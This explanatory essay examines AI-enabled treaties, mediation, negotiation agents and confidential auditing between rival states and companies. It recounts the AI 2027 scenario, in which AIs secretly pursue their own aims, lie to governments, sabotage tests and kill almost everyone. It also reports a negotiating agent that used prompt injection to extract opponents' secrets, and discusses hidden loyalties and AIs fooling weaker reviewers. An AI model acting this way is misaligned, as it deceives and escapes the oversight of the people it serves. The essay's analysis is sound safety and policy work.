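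People who have discussed the idea disagree about whether bargaining or enforcement is the bigger obstacle to cooperation. Those who emphasize bargaining give the example of a couple arguing about the dishes, who struggle to agree on a fair split. Those who emphasize enforcement give the example of large companies, where staff avoid work and managers expand their own power. Everyone might gain if everyone stopped, but nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. Similarly, universities can easily enforce a rule that rewards researchers for publishing papers, but not one that rewards them for working on the most important problems.

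The following example suggests that enforcement is a larger problem for states than bargaining. Suppose states A and B both know that A would have a 90% chance of conquering B in a war, and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead. But as with Clifton's simulated war, A could still invade if it lost the roll, which would raise B's chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%. B could surrender in return for compensation, but A could then seize the compensation too.

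AIs, by contrast, might find it easier to enforce an agreement than to reach one. If two AIs could inspect each other's code, or jointly supervise the construction of their successor, enforcement might be fairly easy, but they would still have to choose among the efficient outcomes and tell a reasonable demand from extortion. However, today's AI systems are neural networks, and their aims are not written down anywhere that a partner could read. An AI clever enough to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. AIs may also be harder to punish than people, because software can copy itself and hide.

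### An AI that enforces a treaty

Two states are unlikely to merge, but for a single agreement they could use a treaty-enforcing AI, a system they build or approve together and empower to carry out the agreement's terms. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that states with conflicting values could design AI systems to represent a compromise between them and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They call the idea speculative, but think it could solve the commitment problems that Fearon described.

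In the earlier ten-year example of a shift in power, B attacks at once because A will be stronger after the first year and could then reopen the terms. If they had agreed to give A 60 of the yearly prize of 100 and B 40, A would receive 540 over the last nine years by keeping the deal, but a fight would be worth 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 to it. Suppose an enforcer will side with whichever country the other attacks. The enforcer can make it safe for B to wait without being able to defeat A. It only has to reduce A's chance of winning from 90% to 61%, because a fight is then worth 539 to A, slightly less than keeping the deal.

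*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes such a system in detail. In its scenario, the American company OpenBrain is racing a Chinese company, DeepCent. The story splits in late 2027, when OpenBrain has evidence that its best AI may be working against it. OpenBrain keeps using that AI in the "race" ending, but shuts it down and builds safer ones in the "slowdown" ending. Both endings lead to a treaty-enforcing AI called Consensus-1.

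| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | An American AI and a Chinese AI, both secretly pursuing their own aims | An American AI that is loyal to its owners and a Chinese AI that secretly pursues its own aims |
| Public purpose | To make America, China and everyone else flourish | To enforce a peace treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want |
| Real purpose | To serve a compromise between the two AIs | To enforce a secret deal in which the American AI gets most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI gets the rest |
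| Result | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 | China's AI systems sabotage their government's response to protests, and it falls around 2030 |

In the slowdown ending, the American AI tells the White House about the secret deal, while the Chinese AI lies to its own government. Kokotajlo and his co-authors recommend neither ending and think the slowdown ending is optimistic about how easily people could make AI safe. The story is not evidence that any of this would happen, but it is a useful test because the precautions in it look reasonable. Both countries take part in the design, and international monitors watch the installation.

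### Who builds it, and how each side inspects it

Neither country would accept an enforcer that the other had built alone. Joint design would not help much if one country's engineers, or the AI systems assisting them, were far better than the other's. The stronger side could give the enforcer a hidden loyalty that the weaker side could not detect.

In *AI 2027*, monitoring can confirm that both countries have installed Consensus-1, but not what Consensus-1 will eventually do. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats correctly warn China that its AI is probably disloyal and offer to prove it if they can examine the system. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run American tests on their own computers. The AI passes, though it may have sabotaged the tests. A lie detector would not settle the question, because China would distrust an American one and its own AI might have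 tampered with a Chinese one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think people could eventually learn to inspect AI systems much more thoroughly than they can inspect one another. Developers could test a system in thousands of simulated crises, including some meant to provoke bad behaviour, and perhaps read its thoughts directly. But they wrote in 2023 that nobody had solved the problem of controlling what AI systems aim for, and that is still true.

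How sure the parties need to be of the enforcer depends on what happens without a deal. In the ten-year example, B expects 390 from fighting now and 400 from the agreement. Suppose B gets nothing if the enforcer turns out to serve A. B should then accept the enforcer only if B thinks the chance of this is below 2.5%. If war would reduce each side's payoff by 200 instead of 10, B would expect only 200 from fighting and should accept any risk below 50%. States that fear war enough might therefore have good reason to hand power to a system they have barely managed to check.

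### What it controls

Consensus-1 gets its power from the chips it runs on. In the scenario, factories switch to making chips that can run only AI systems that comply with the treaty, and that show signs of any tampering. Both countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace, so neither can gain an advantage by backing out halfway. They do not need to find every old chip, because once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat the AI running on its own chips. This makes the promise very firm, but it also means that neither government controls most of its own AI.

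*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article, makes a more modest proposal that involves no shared enforcer. Each state would keep its own AI agents and design them to follow its orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty. For example, an agent would refuse a general's order to attack a rival's power grid if the treaty forbade it. This might help with promises that a state would be tempted to break later, such as a leading country's promise to share the benefits of AI with countries that agreed not to race.

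Such agents cannot bind a state that acts through people or undisclosed agents. The arrangement becomes more useful as AI does more of a government's work, because a state that gave up its treaty-following agents would find it hard to function. Rivals would still need to verify which agents a state was using. But each government would keep its own forces, and a faulty agent would cause less damage than a faulty Consensus-1.

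### What happens if it makes a mistake

Suppose the enforcer mistakes a weather-forecasting project in country A for a secret AI training run and shuts down the computers. If A can correct the enforcer alone, A can also switch the enforcer off whenever it wants to cheat. The designers of Consensus-1 avoid this by making the treaty its highest priority, above any later orders or attempts to retrain it, but this also prevents anyone from correcting its mistakes.

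The two countries could each hold a key, so that they could change the enforcer only if both agreed. This would let them fix mistakes that hurt both of them, but not the weather-forecasting mistake if B gained from A's loss and refused to turn its key. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as a democratic vote. For a treaty, this could be a panel with members from neutral countries, though the parties would then have to trust the panel.

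Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also discuss ways to keep an AI system from drifting away from its original aims. Its operators could regularly restart it from a saved copy, or ask many copies with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If nine copies each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. But copies of one system share its training, and if all nine had the same flaw, the majority would be wrong as often as a single copy.

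These methods might make agreements last too long. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run by AI could pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years. A compromise that suited two governments in 2030 could still bind people long after both had disappeared. The parties could set an expiry date, but a state that expected to be stronger by then would have reason to wait for it, and its rival would again have a reason to attack first.

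### Whether the AIs that draft the treaty serve themselves

The AIs in both endings negotiate well. They know their own strength, have no pride to protect, and find a deal that leaves each of them better off than a war would. But in both endings, at least one of them is not negotiating for the people it represents. In the race ending neither is, and the two AIs have more in common with each other than with their owners.

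Adding a second AI to check the first does not help if both gain from deceiving people. Governments could have older and weaker systems review a draft, as China does with its safety tests, but a much more capable AI might fool those systems. Governments could also insist on a treaty short enough for their own lawyers and engineers to understand completely. They would lose some terms that only an AI could have found, but it would be much harder to hide anything in the text. Even then, they would need to know that the enforcer would follow the treaty.

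The scenario's governments consider a deal earlier, in December 2027, when people are still more or less in charge and engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify it. The talks fail because neither government wants to appear to be giving in, and neither believes the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. They sign a treaty only after AI systems have become better than any human at persuasion and have won their leaders' trust.

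*AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario from Kokotajlo's team, describes what the team would like to happen instead. In it, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway increases in AI capability. Superintelligence does not arrive until 2040, after a decade spent learning to make it safe and keeping the process reversible. Because the agreement comes before superintelligence, no superhuman AI can draft it for its own benefit, but the two governments also have to enforce it without superhuman help.

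## Whether an AI go-between can find deals when each side hides its interests

An enforcer is useful only once the parties have agreed on terms. They may fail to agree even when a good deal exists, because each side pretends to want it less than it does in the hope of getting more. Forethought proposes an AI mediator that hears each side in confidence. But economists proved in 1983 that no mediator who has to take the parties' word can find every deal worth making, and a more intelligent mediator would face the same limit. Experiments with AI mediators and delegates have produced some good results, though often in settings that gave people little reason to lie.

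### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

A seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows their own value for the object, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer values it more, which is half the time. The gain from a trade is the difference between the two values, so the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a trade as zero.

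Suppose both sides name a price at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. If both named their true values, they would never miss a worthwhile trade. But a buyer who names a little less pays less whenever the trade still goes through, and a seller has the same reason to name a little more. When each side adjusts its price by the amount that serves it best, the seller names two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer names two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for 0.52, while a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

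Under these rules the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That happens 28% of the time and yields an average gain of 9/64, about 84% of what they would gain if every worthwhile trade happened. According to *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983), no other rules would do better on average as long as either side can walk away and no outsider adds money. Under the same conditions, the paper's general theorem is that some worthwhile trades must fail whenever the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value in each range is possible.

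The proof also covers mediators, including AI mediators of any intelligence. Suppose a mediator privately asks each side for its true value, then shades the price on its behalf exactly as that side would have done. The parties now have no reason to lie, but they miss the same trades as before. Any bargaining procedure can be replaced by a mediator of this kind, so it is enough to study mediators to whom the parties have reason to tell the truth.

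A mediator could get both sides to state their true values, and complete every worthwhile trade, by subsidizing the trades. It would charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither could improve its price by lying, because its own statement does not affect what it pays or receives. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.6, and the mediator supplies the other 0.2. On average the mediator would have to supply 1/6, which is as much as the trades are worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

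### How much is left for a mediator to gain

The two sides could also do without a mediator and accept or refuse a fixed price of 0.5. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate how well this works in the same example:

| Rule | How often they trade | Average gain | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever the buyer values the object more | 50% | 1/6 | 100% |
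| Best possible rules without a subsidy | 28% | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 25% | 1/8 | 75% |

The best possible mediator therefore improves on a fixed price by only nine percentage points. It also depends on each side having correct beliefs about the other, whereas with a fixed price each side only needs to know whether the price is acceptable to it. The mediator can do worse under other distributions of values. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best rules without a subsidy always capture at least half of the ideal gain, and in some cases barely more than half. Economists previously knew only that the worst case lay between 32% and 74%.

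The example has one object and one price, while a deal about AI development might have dozens of terms. Much of a mediator's value could come from finding a package that neither side had thought of or dared to suggest, such as the four-month halt to large training runs in the story of Alder and Birch. The theorem limits how well a mediator can get the parties to accept a deal once the options are known, but it does not measure the value of finding new options.

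In the example, the trades that fail are those with the least to gain, so the best rules lose 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the value. If a slowdown would make both sides much safer, and both know it, hidden interests are less likely to prevent it. They are no obstacle at all if the seller's value is never above 0.4 and the buyer's is never below 0.6, because a price of 0.5 always works. The theorem applies when the parties cannot be sure that any deal is worth making, for instance because one of them may be convinced that it can win the AI race at little risk.

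Even a deal that is certain to benefit both sides can fail if one of them can do better by bargaining hard. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, A did not know whether a fight would cost B 10 or 30. A mediator could propose 60 for A and 40 for B, which both sides would prefer to a fight in either case. But A expects 80 on average from demanding 90 and risking a fight, so it has no reason to let the mediator propose that split.

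McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, extended the theorem and applied it to Coase's argument that free bargaining leads to efficient outcomes. They found that when each side's gain or loss is private and equally likely to take any value in a range, even the most efficient rules lean towards the status quo. In an AI race, the status quo is that companies and countries keep racing.

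### A mediator that can check what it hears

This is why Forethought accepts that lying to its mediator will sometimes benefit a side, and hopes only to make such cases rare or hard to recognise. Its suggestion of publishing the mediator's code for high-stakes talks may make them easier to recognise, because each side's delegate could run a private copy and test thousands of lies to see which gets the best terms.

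A more promising approach is to change the theorem's assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that nobody can check what the parties say about their values. An AI mediator might be able to inspect a company's records, if it could keep them secret. If Alder said it needed four months to repair its model, the mediator could check that claim against the engineers' reports.

Suppose the mediator in the buyer-and-seller example could verify both values and always set the price halfway between them. The two sides would make every worthwhile trade, and each would gain an average of 0.083 instead of 0.070. But both would have to open their records. If the mediator could verify only the seller's value, the only way to get every worthwhile trade without a subsidy would be to let the buyer keep the entire gain. A company that expected its rival to stay secretive would therefore have little reason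 to open its own records first.

Some parties would also do worse under mutual inspection. A buyer with a value of 1 can expect a gain of 0.28 from the secretive price-naming game but only 0.25 from inspection, because secrecy lets it hide how badly it wants the object. Any buyer with a value above about 0.85 does better with secrecy. Such a buyer might still accept inspection, because refusing would hint that its value is high. Inspection is also limited by what records contain. They can show how long a repair will take, but may not show how much a president would sacrifice to be first.

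Economists have found other exceptions to the theorem. It assumes that one side's value tells you nothing about the other's, but the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work by Preston McAfee and Philip Reny showing that the result depends on how information is distributed. For example, if two AI companies learned how dangerous their models were from similar tests, a mediator could compare their reports and question any differences. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is. Garratt and Pycia drop this assumption in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) and find that efficient trade is possible if what the parties want does not depend too strongly on what they are hiding.

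### Common ground among people with little to hide

An experiment tests whether a mediator can handle hidden interests only if the participants want different things and could gain by misleading the mediator. The best-known experiment on AI mediation, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), met neither condition fully. The researchers built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it on British adults, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five.

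Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. After a vote among the top drafts, the participants wrote criticisms of the winning statement, and the system produced new drafts.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the person's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. In about two-thirds of cases in other trials, participants preferred the version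 revised after their criticisms. Group members' views also became more similar after the mediated discussion, but not when they only read one another's opinions.

The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of UK residents. *Computation and Deliberation*, a critical commentary on Blog@CACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound. But the human mediators were fellow participants with brief training, so the experiment does not show that the machine would outperform a professional diplomat. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later assessment by Tessler's team, notes that human mediators are competitive in groups as small as these. The machine's main advantages are that it takes seconds instead of minutes and might be able to handle thousands of opinions, but these would be of little use in talks between two governments.

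The participants disagreed sincerely, but they had nothing to win or lose, since no group statement could change the voting age. They also had no secrets useful to the others. Tessler and colleagues say that real uses would need participants prepared to contribute in good faith. In a later assessment, they warn that a mediator which adds up how strongly people feel may reward those who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine avoids this by using only each person's predicted ranking of the drafts. A ranking is enough to choose a statement, but working out how much Alder should pay Birch for two extra months requires knowing how much those months are worth to each company.

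Spang and Coeckelbergh, in *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, object to treating everyone alike when some people have more at stake than others. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews the work of other critics, who argue that approval of a statement is too weak a measure of success and that participants must be able to trace and contest how the machine has used their contributions. A government negotiating over its security would surely insist on being able to do so, but this would be hard to reconcile with confidentiality, because a full account of how the mediator reached a proposal would reveal what the other side had told it.

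### Delegates that bargain against each other

People who use the Habermas Machine have to read and write everything themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes handing the discussion to AI representatives instead, which is closer to Forethought's delegates. Once each party has its own agent, researchers can see how the agents behave when they have opposed goals and secrets to protect.

The largest such study is a competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had every agent negotiate with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. The others were a lease and a job offer, where both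 sides could gain by giving way on different issues.

Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals, so they earned more overall in the lease and the job offer, despite getting worse terms in the deals they made. Agents with domineering instructions got better terms for themselves but created less value for the two sides together. The best all-round agent prepared at length before each negotiation, working out its own limits and the other side's likely priorities, and guarded these notes from its opponents. It reached a deal 81% of the time and outperformed more than 90% of the agents at both creating and claiming value.

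The agent that claimed the most value cheated by using prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the AI system reading it obeys them as if they came from its owner. This got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, and it then pressed for more whenever they offered less than it knew they would accept. The other agents rated it among the worst to deal with, so it did not win the overall prize. A country negotiating once over something vital might accept a bad rating to learn its rival's secrets.

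The competition involved conflicting goals and private information, and the information evidently leaked. But the stakes were fictional, and other AI agents supplied most of the ratings of how satisfying a negotiation was. These ratings agreed only moderately with human negotiators' ratings. Stronger models might resist such crude attacks, although a state's intelligence service would try better ones.

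In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed the employees about what they might sell or buy and at what prices. Each employee's agent then received $100 and traded in an online market without consulting the employee. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. When asked whether each deal had favoured one side, the employees gave ratings close to the middle of the scale, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

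Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market whose deals did not count. In two of them, it secretly gave about half the employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. The people with the weaker model did not notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

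Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had asked for in their interviews. In the competition, friendly and domineering agents got quite different results. The two findings may be compatible, because every agent in the competition ran on the same model, so only the instructions could make a difference. The competition was also far larger, which made smaller effects detectable.

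Employees selling old belongings to colleagues have only a little reason to hide their lowest price. The results also cannot show how many worthwhile trades the agents missed, which is the loss the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem predicts. The finding about unequal agents probably applies better to rival powers. A government with a weaker agent might get a poor deal and be unable to tell from the deal itself. If it suspected this, it might refuse terms that were fair.

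### One agent for everyone, or one for each

If separate agents exploit or misunderstand each other, the parties might do better to share a single agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a shared one in 77 scenarios, with up to five AI models. In some scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers competed to get their code into a release before a deadline, or patients urgently needed appointments at a full clinic. In the rest, groups ordered food or booked a trip together.

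The table shows results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome for the group. The separate agents could message each other.

| Task | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Meeting a release deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Booking urgent patients | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

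In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as paying more than an even share so the others could pay less. A shared agent carried out the request about twice as often as separate agents.

Conflicting interests explain only part of this. As teams sharing a budget grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents placing a group order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases they had not read it when they paid. In more than half of the group orders and bookings by Claude models, at least one agent also made a baseless claim about a person, according to Opus 5, itself a Claude model. The researchers did not check its judgements against people's. An AI delegate that invented its government's position could do serious damage in a negotiation.

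Simple rules fixed many of these failures. When the system blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 orders and bookings met the request, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without the rule. Separate agents at the clinic did better with clearer instructions about booking patients than the shared agent had done without those instructions. A similar rule for diplomacy might forbid a delegate to accept a deal until it had read every message and its government had confirmed its position.

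One of the fixes resembles an AI mediator. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues kept a separate agent for each researcher and added a leader agent, which had no jobs of its own and gave the others directions. Teams did better with a leader than without one, even when the leader could only advise. When the leader was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than a single shared agent. This is encouraging for parties that would never agree to share one agent, which presumably includes rival states.

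But the agents had little reason to mislead the leader. Each passed on its user's needs, and the requests competed only mildly, which left room for compromise. The leader also tried to maximize the total value across all users, which can mean that one user's jobs never run. A researcher might accept that, but a state told to give up its own project for the common good could leave the talks.

### Bargaining once, with a great deal at stake

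Forethought's design is for parties who have opposed interests, have reason to lie about their secrets, and talk through a neutral mediator. None of these experiments had all three features. The Habermas Machine mediated between people who had no reason to lie, the agents in the competition and in Project Deal had no mediator, and the leader in *Worse Together* heard mostly honest requests. Researchers could test the combination at modest cost by giving people secret values, paying them according to the deals they reach, and letting them tell an AI mediator whatever they like. As a benchmark, the theorem implies that when values are drawn evenly from 0 to 1, a mediator that cannot check anything should get at most 84% of the possible gain. One that can inspect some evidence might get more.

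Results from such experiments are averages over many negotiations. A marketplace that loses 16% of its possible gains is still a good one, because its users can make other trades later. A good average is less reassuring for the United States and China, which might have only one chance to agree on limits before an AI race becomes hard to stop.

A commenter on Forethought's *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* worries that if every negotiation system runs on the same kind of model, they will all mishandle the same kinds of conflict and favour the same positions. Two rival states could avoid this by each using its own model. But one model would probably be better at bargaining, and Project Deal suggests that the side with the weaker model may not find out.

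## Whether AI can verify an agreement without exposing secrets

Two rivals that agree to slow AI development each need a way to check that the other is complying. But an inspection close enough to catch cheating may also expose legitimate secrets. For instance, an inspector might have to read a company's training code to establish that it has not trained a forbidden model, and that code may contain the methods that keep the company ahead. A less thorough inspection would protect those methods but might miss a violation.

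AI might help verify an agreement without exposing secrets, because people can erase an AI inspector's memory afterwards. The essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that refusing an inspection amounts to a confession if the inspection demonstrably exposes none of a company's or government's legitimate secrets. One reader replied that a sufficiently wary organisation treats any outsider with access as a security risk, and that those who propose an inspection usually have to show that the risk is worth taking.

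### Structured transparency

A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example of structured transparency because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing its other contents. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which uses this example, calls for rules on who can learn the agreed facts, when they can learn them, and what they can do with them.

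Three problems make it hard to verify an agreement without exposing secrets. Anyone who receives information can usually copy it and use it for something else. Proving one fact also often means revealing others. A driver's licence shows an address as well as an age, but a doorman would not accept a date of birth cut out of the card. A trusted inspector can deal with both problems, but then someone has to oversee the inspector.

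Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five requirements, which would apply to a check on a company's training runs as follows:

| Requirement | In a check on training runs |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Neither the rival nor the inspector's operator can read the company's code and logs |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the findings to the code |
| Input verification | The logs really come from the company's computers |
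| Output verification | The inspector really applied the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Neither side can change the rules alone |

Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, suggests several ways to protect secrets during verification. Redaction removes sensitive details, rate limits restrict how much anyone can ask, and filters block questions outside the agreed purpose. AI can search the data for signs of a particular threat, so that no official needs to read everyone's records. Drexler counts reliability, computing cost and trust among the difficulties.

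Companies can sometimes use cryptography, instead of an inspector, to check an agreement without exposing secrets. Suppose three AI companies want to know how much computing power they used in total, but none will reveal its own figure. Alder used 30 units, Birch 50 and Cedar 15. Alder picks a random number below 1,000, say 412, adds its 30, and privately passes 442 to Birch. Birch adds 50 and passes 492 to Cedar, which adds 15 and returns 507 to Alder. Alder subtracts 412 and announces the total, 95. (Whenever a sum reaches 1,000, they subtract 1,000.) Before the announcement, Birch and Cedar have seen only numbers that look random. Alder and Cedar could still work out Birch's figure by comparing the number Alder sent with the one Cedar received, which more elaborate methods can prevent. But no method of this kind stops Birch from understating its use by adding 10 instead of 50.

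Cryptography works best on questions that a programmer can state exactly. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, such proofs are ready for use when the secret data is small, an algorithm can interpret it, and everyone already accepts it as authentic. An AI company's training records do not meet these conditions.

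### A confidential AI auditor checks a training cap

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of AI training. Checking such a limit is a natural job for the confidential AI auditor that Forethought describes. Suppose Alder and Birch, the two companies that were negotiating a delay, agree that for 120 days neither will use more than 1 million chip-hours on any one training run. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.) Birch has 1,000 chips. It wants to go on training small models for its bank without Alder learning about the bank. An audit of Birch might go like this:

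1. The companies choose an AI model as the auditor and agree on two questions. Did any run exceed the limit, and did Birch disguise one large run as several small ones?
2. Birch gives the auditor its code, training data, job logs and electricity records, on computers that Alder cannot reach.
3. The auditor looks for missing records. In 120 days, 1,000 chips can work for 2.88 million chip-hours. Birch's logs show twelve runs of 200,000 chip-hours each, or 2.4 million in total, and repairs account for 180,000 more. The auditor asks about the other 300,000, and Birch produces logs of some failed experiments.
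4. The auditor looks for links between the runs. If six of them were stages in training the same model, they would amount to one run of 1.2 million chip-hours, which is over the limit.
5. The auditor writes a report that answers the two questions. It also states how good its access to the data was and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. Both companies receive the report.
6. The operator deletes Birch's data from the auditor's servers.

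An ordinary program could do the arithmetic. AI is more useful for judgements, such as whether the failed experiments look genuine, or whether Birch trained one model only to write training data for another. Human experts could make these judgements too, but they would remember the bank afterwards.

Restricting Alder to agreed questions matters because even yes-or-no answers reveal some information. If Alder could keep asking whether Birch's largest run exceeded some new size, ten answers would be enough to identify one size among 1,024 possibilities. Drexler's rate limits and query filters are meant to prevent this.

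### A trusted model instead of a proof

In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe such an auditor in more technical detail. They propose "trusted capable model environments", in which an AI model does work that people would otherwise give to a trusted third party. The model must be good enough at the task and keep no memory of it. The parties fix in advance what information can enter and leave, and must be able to check that the system keeps to these limits.

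In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data safely, and the business wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model and the exact wording of its instructions. The model examines the business's code and database, but the system releases only the word "YES" or "NO".

A cryptographic proof is more reliable than a trusted model, because cheating would require breaking a mathematical assumption that experts have studied for years. With a trusted model, the parties rely on the model's competence and the computer's isolation, without a proof of either. But the model can handle questions that nobody knows how to write as a formula, and using it takes much less computation than running the same model under encryption. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites one such encrypted system that takes about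 five minutes to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word.

Models can be a poor choice for questions that have exact answers. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, to check whether solutions to a map-colouring puzzle broke the rules, and it was right only 35% of the time. It did better at writing a program to check the solutions, and newer models are much stronger at both. An auditor can use ordinary code for the exact parts of its work and a model for the rest.

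For Alder to rely on the audit and Birch to allow it, four conditions must hold. The agreed model must be the one running, and Birch's secrets must not leak. The records must be complete and genuine, and no one can have fooled the model or given it a secret loyalty.

### Showing which model is running

Special hardware called a trusted execution environment can do most of this. It is a protected part of a computer where the owner cannot read or alter a running program. The hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the model and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Alder compares this with the fingerprint of the agreed model, and even a tiny change to the model would produce a mismatch. Alder also supplies a fresh random number for the hardware to sign, so that Birch cannot reuse an old signature.

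Duddu and He built what they call the first working version of the kind of environment Shumailov and colleagues had proposed. It ran fairly small language models on an Intel processor and an Nvidia AI chip. Fingerprinting a model took about a minute, and the signatures for each task added less than 0.2% to the running time.

However, everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Intel and Nvidia are both American companies, so China might suspect that the US government could obtain the signing keys. Duddu and He also do not consider attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use. If both sides insist on a public model so that they can examine it, a cheater can test tricks on its own copy until one works.

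Governments might find it easier to trust a machine that their own engineers have inspected than a manufacturer's signature. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building a model into a chip, X-raying the chip to compare it with its blueprints, and running the chip inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Forethought suggests research into how to show exactly what code a computer is running when both parties are in the room with it.

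### Keeping the secrets inside

Secure hardware does not stop a model from revealing a secret in its answer. Duddu and He tested three models on private documents in which they had marked some details as secret. They retrained each model to resist attempts to extract these details. A separate AI model then checked every answer and rewrote any that leaked a secret. The table gives the range of results across the three models and three kinds of task. Hints and paraphrases count as leaks.

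| Kind of question | Answers that leaked, without defences | With both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–21% | 0–4% |
| Designed to extract secrets | 49–100% | 0–4% |
| Asking for secrets indirectly | 15–100% | 1–5% |

This is a large improvement, but an opponent might ask the inspector many questions. If each hostile question had an independent 3% chance of extracting a secret, five questions would have a 14% chance of extracting at least one, and fifty would have a 78% chance. The agreed list of questions therefore has to be short even when the defences are good.

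The experiment was also easier than an audit of Birch because software had marked the secrets in advance, and they were mostly items such as names and places. A valuable training method is harder to mark because someone could describe it in many ways. Allowing only "YES" or "NO" answers would prevent most of these leaks, but Alder would learn nothing about the reasons for an answer or any gaps in the evidence.

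The computer's operator might also learn something by seeing which records the model opens. To prevent this, Duddu and He had the model read every record in a fixed order. This reduced an observer's chance of identifying a relevant record from 63% to 5%. But the method becomes too slow with more than about 100,000 records, and an AI company could easily have more.

### Checking that the records are complete and genuine

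An honest auditor will still reach the wrong conclusion if Birch gives it false records or owns undeclared chips. Detecting either problem has to depend mostly on chips and human inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and divides the problem into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones.

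They think known chips are manageable. Inspectors would gather the chips in data centres with tamper-proof cameras and measure the power they draw and the traffic between them. Some chips could also record or restrict their own use. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones.

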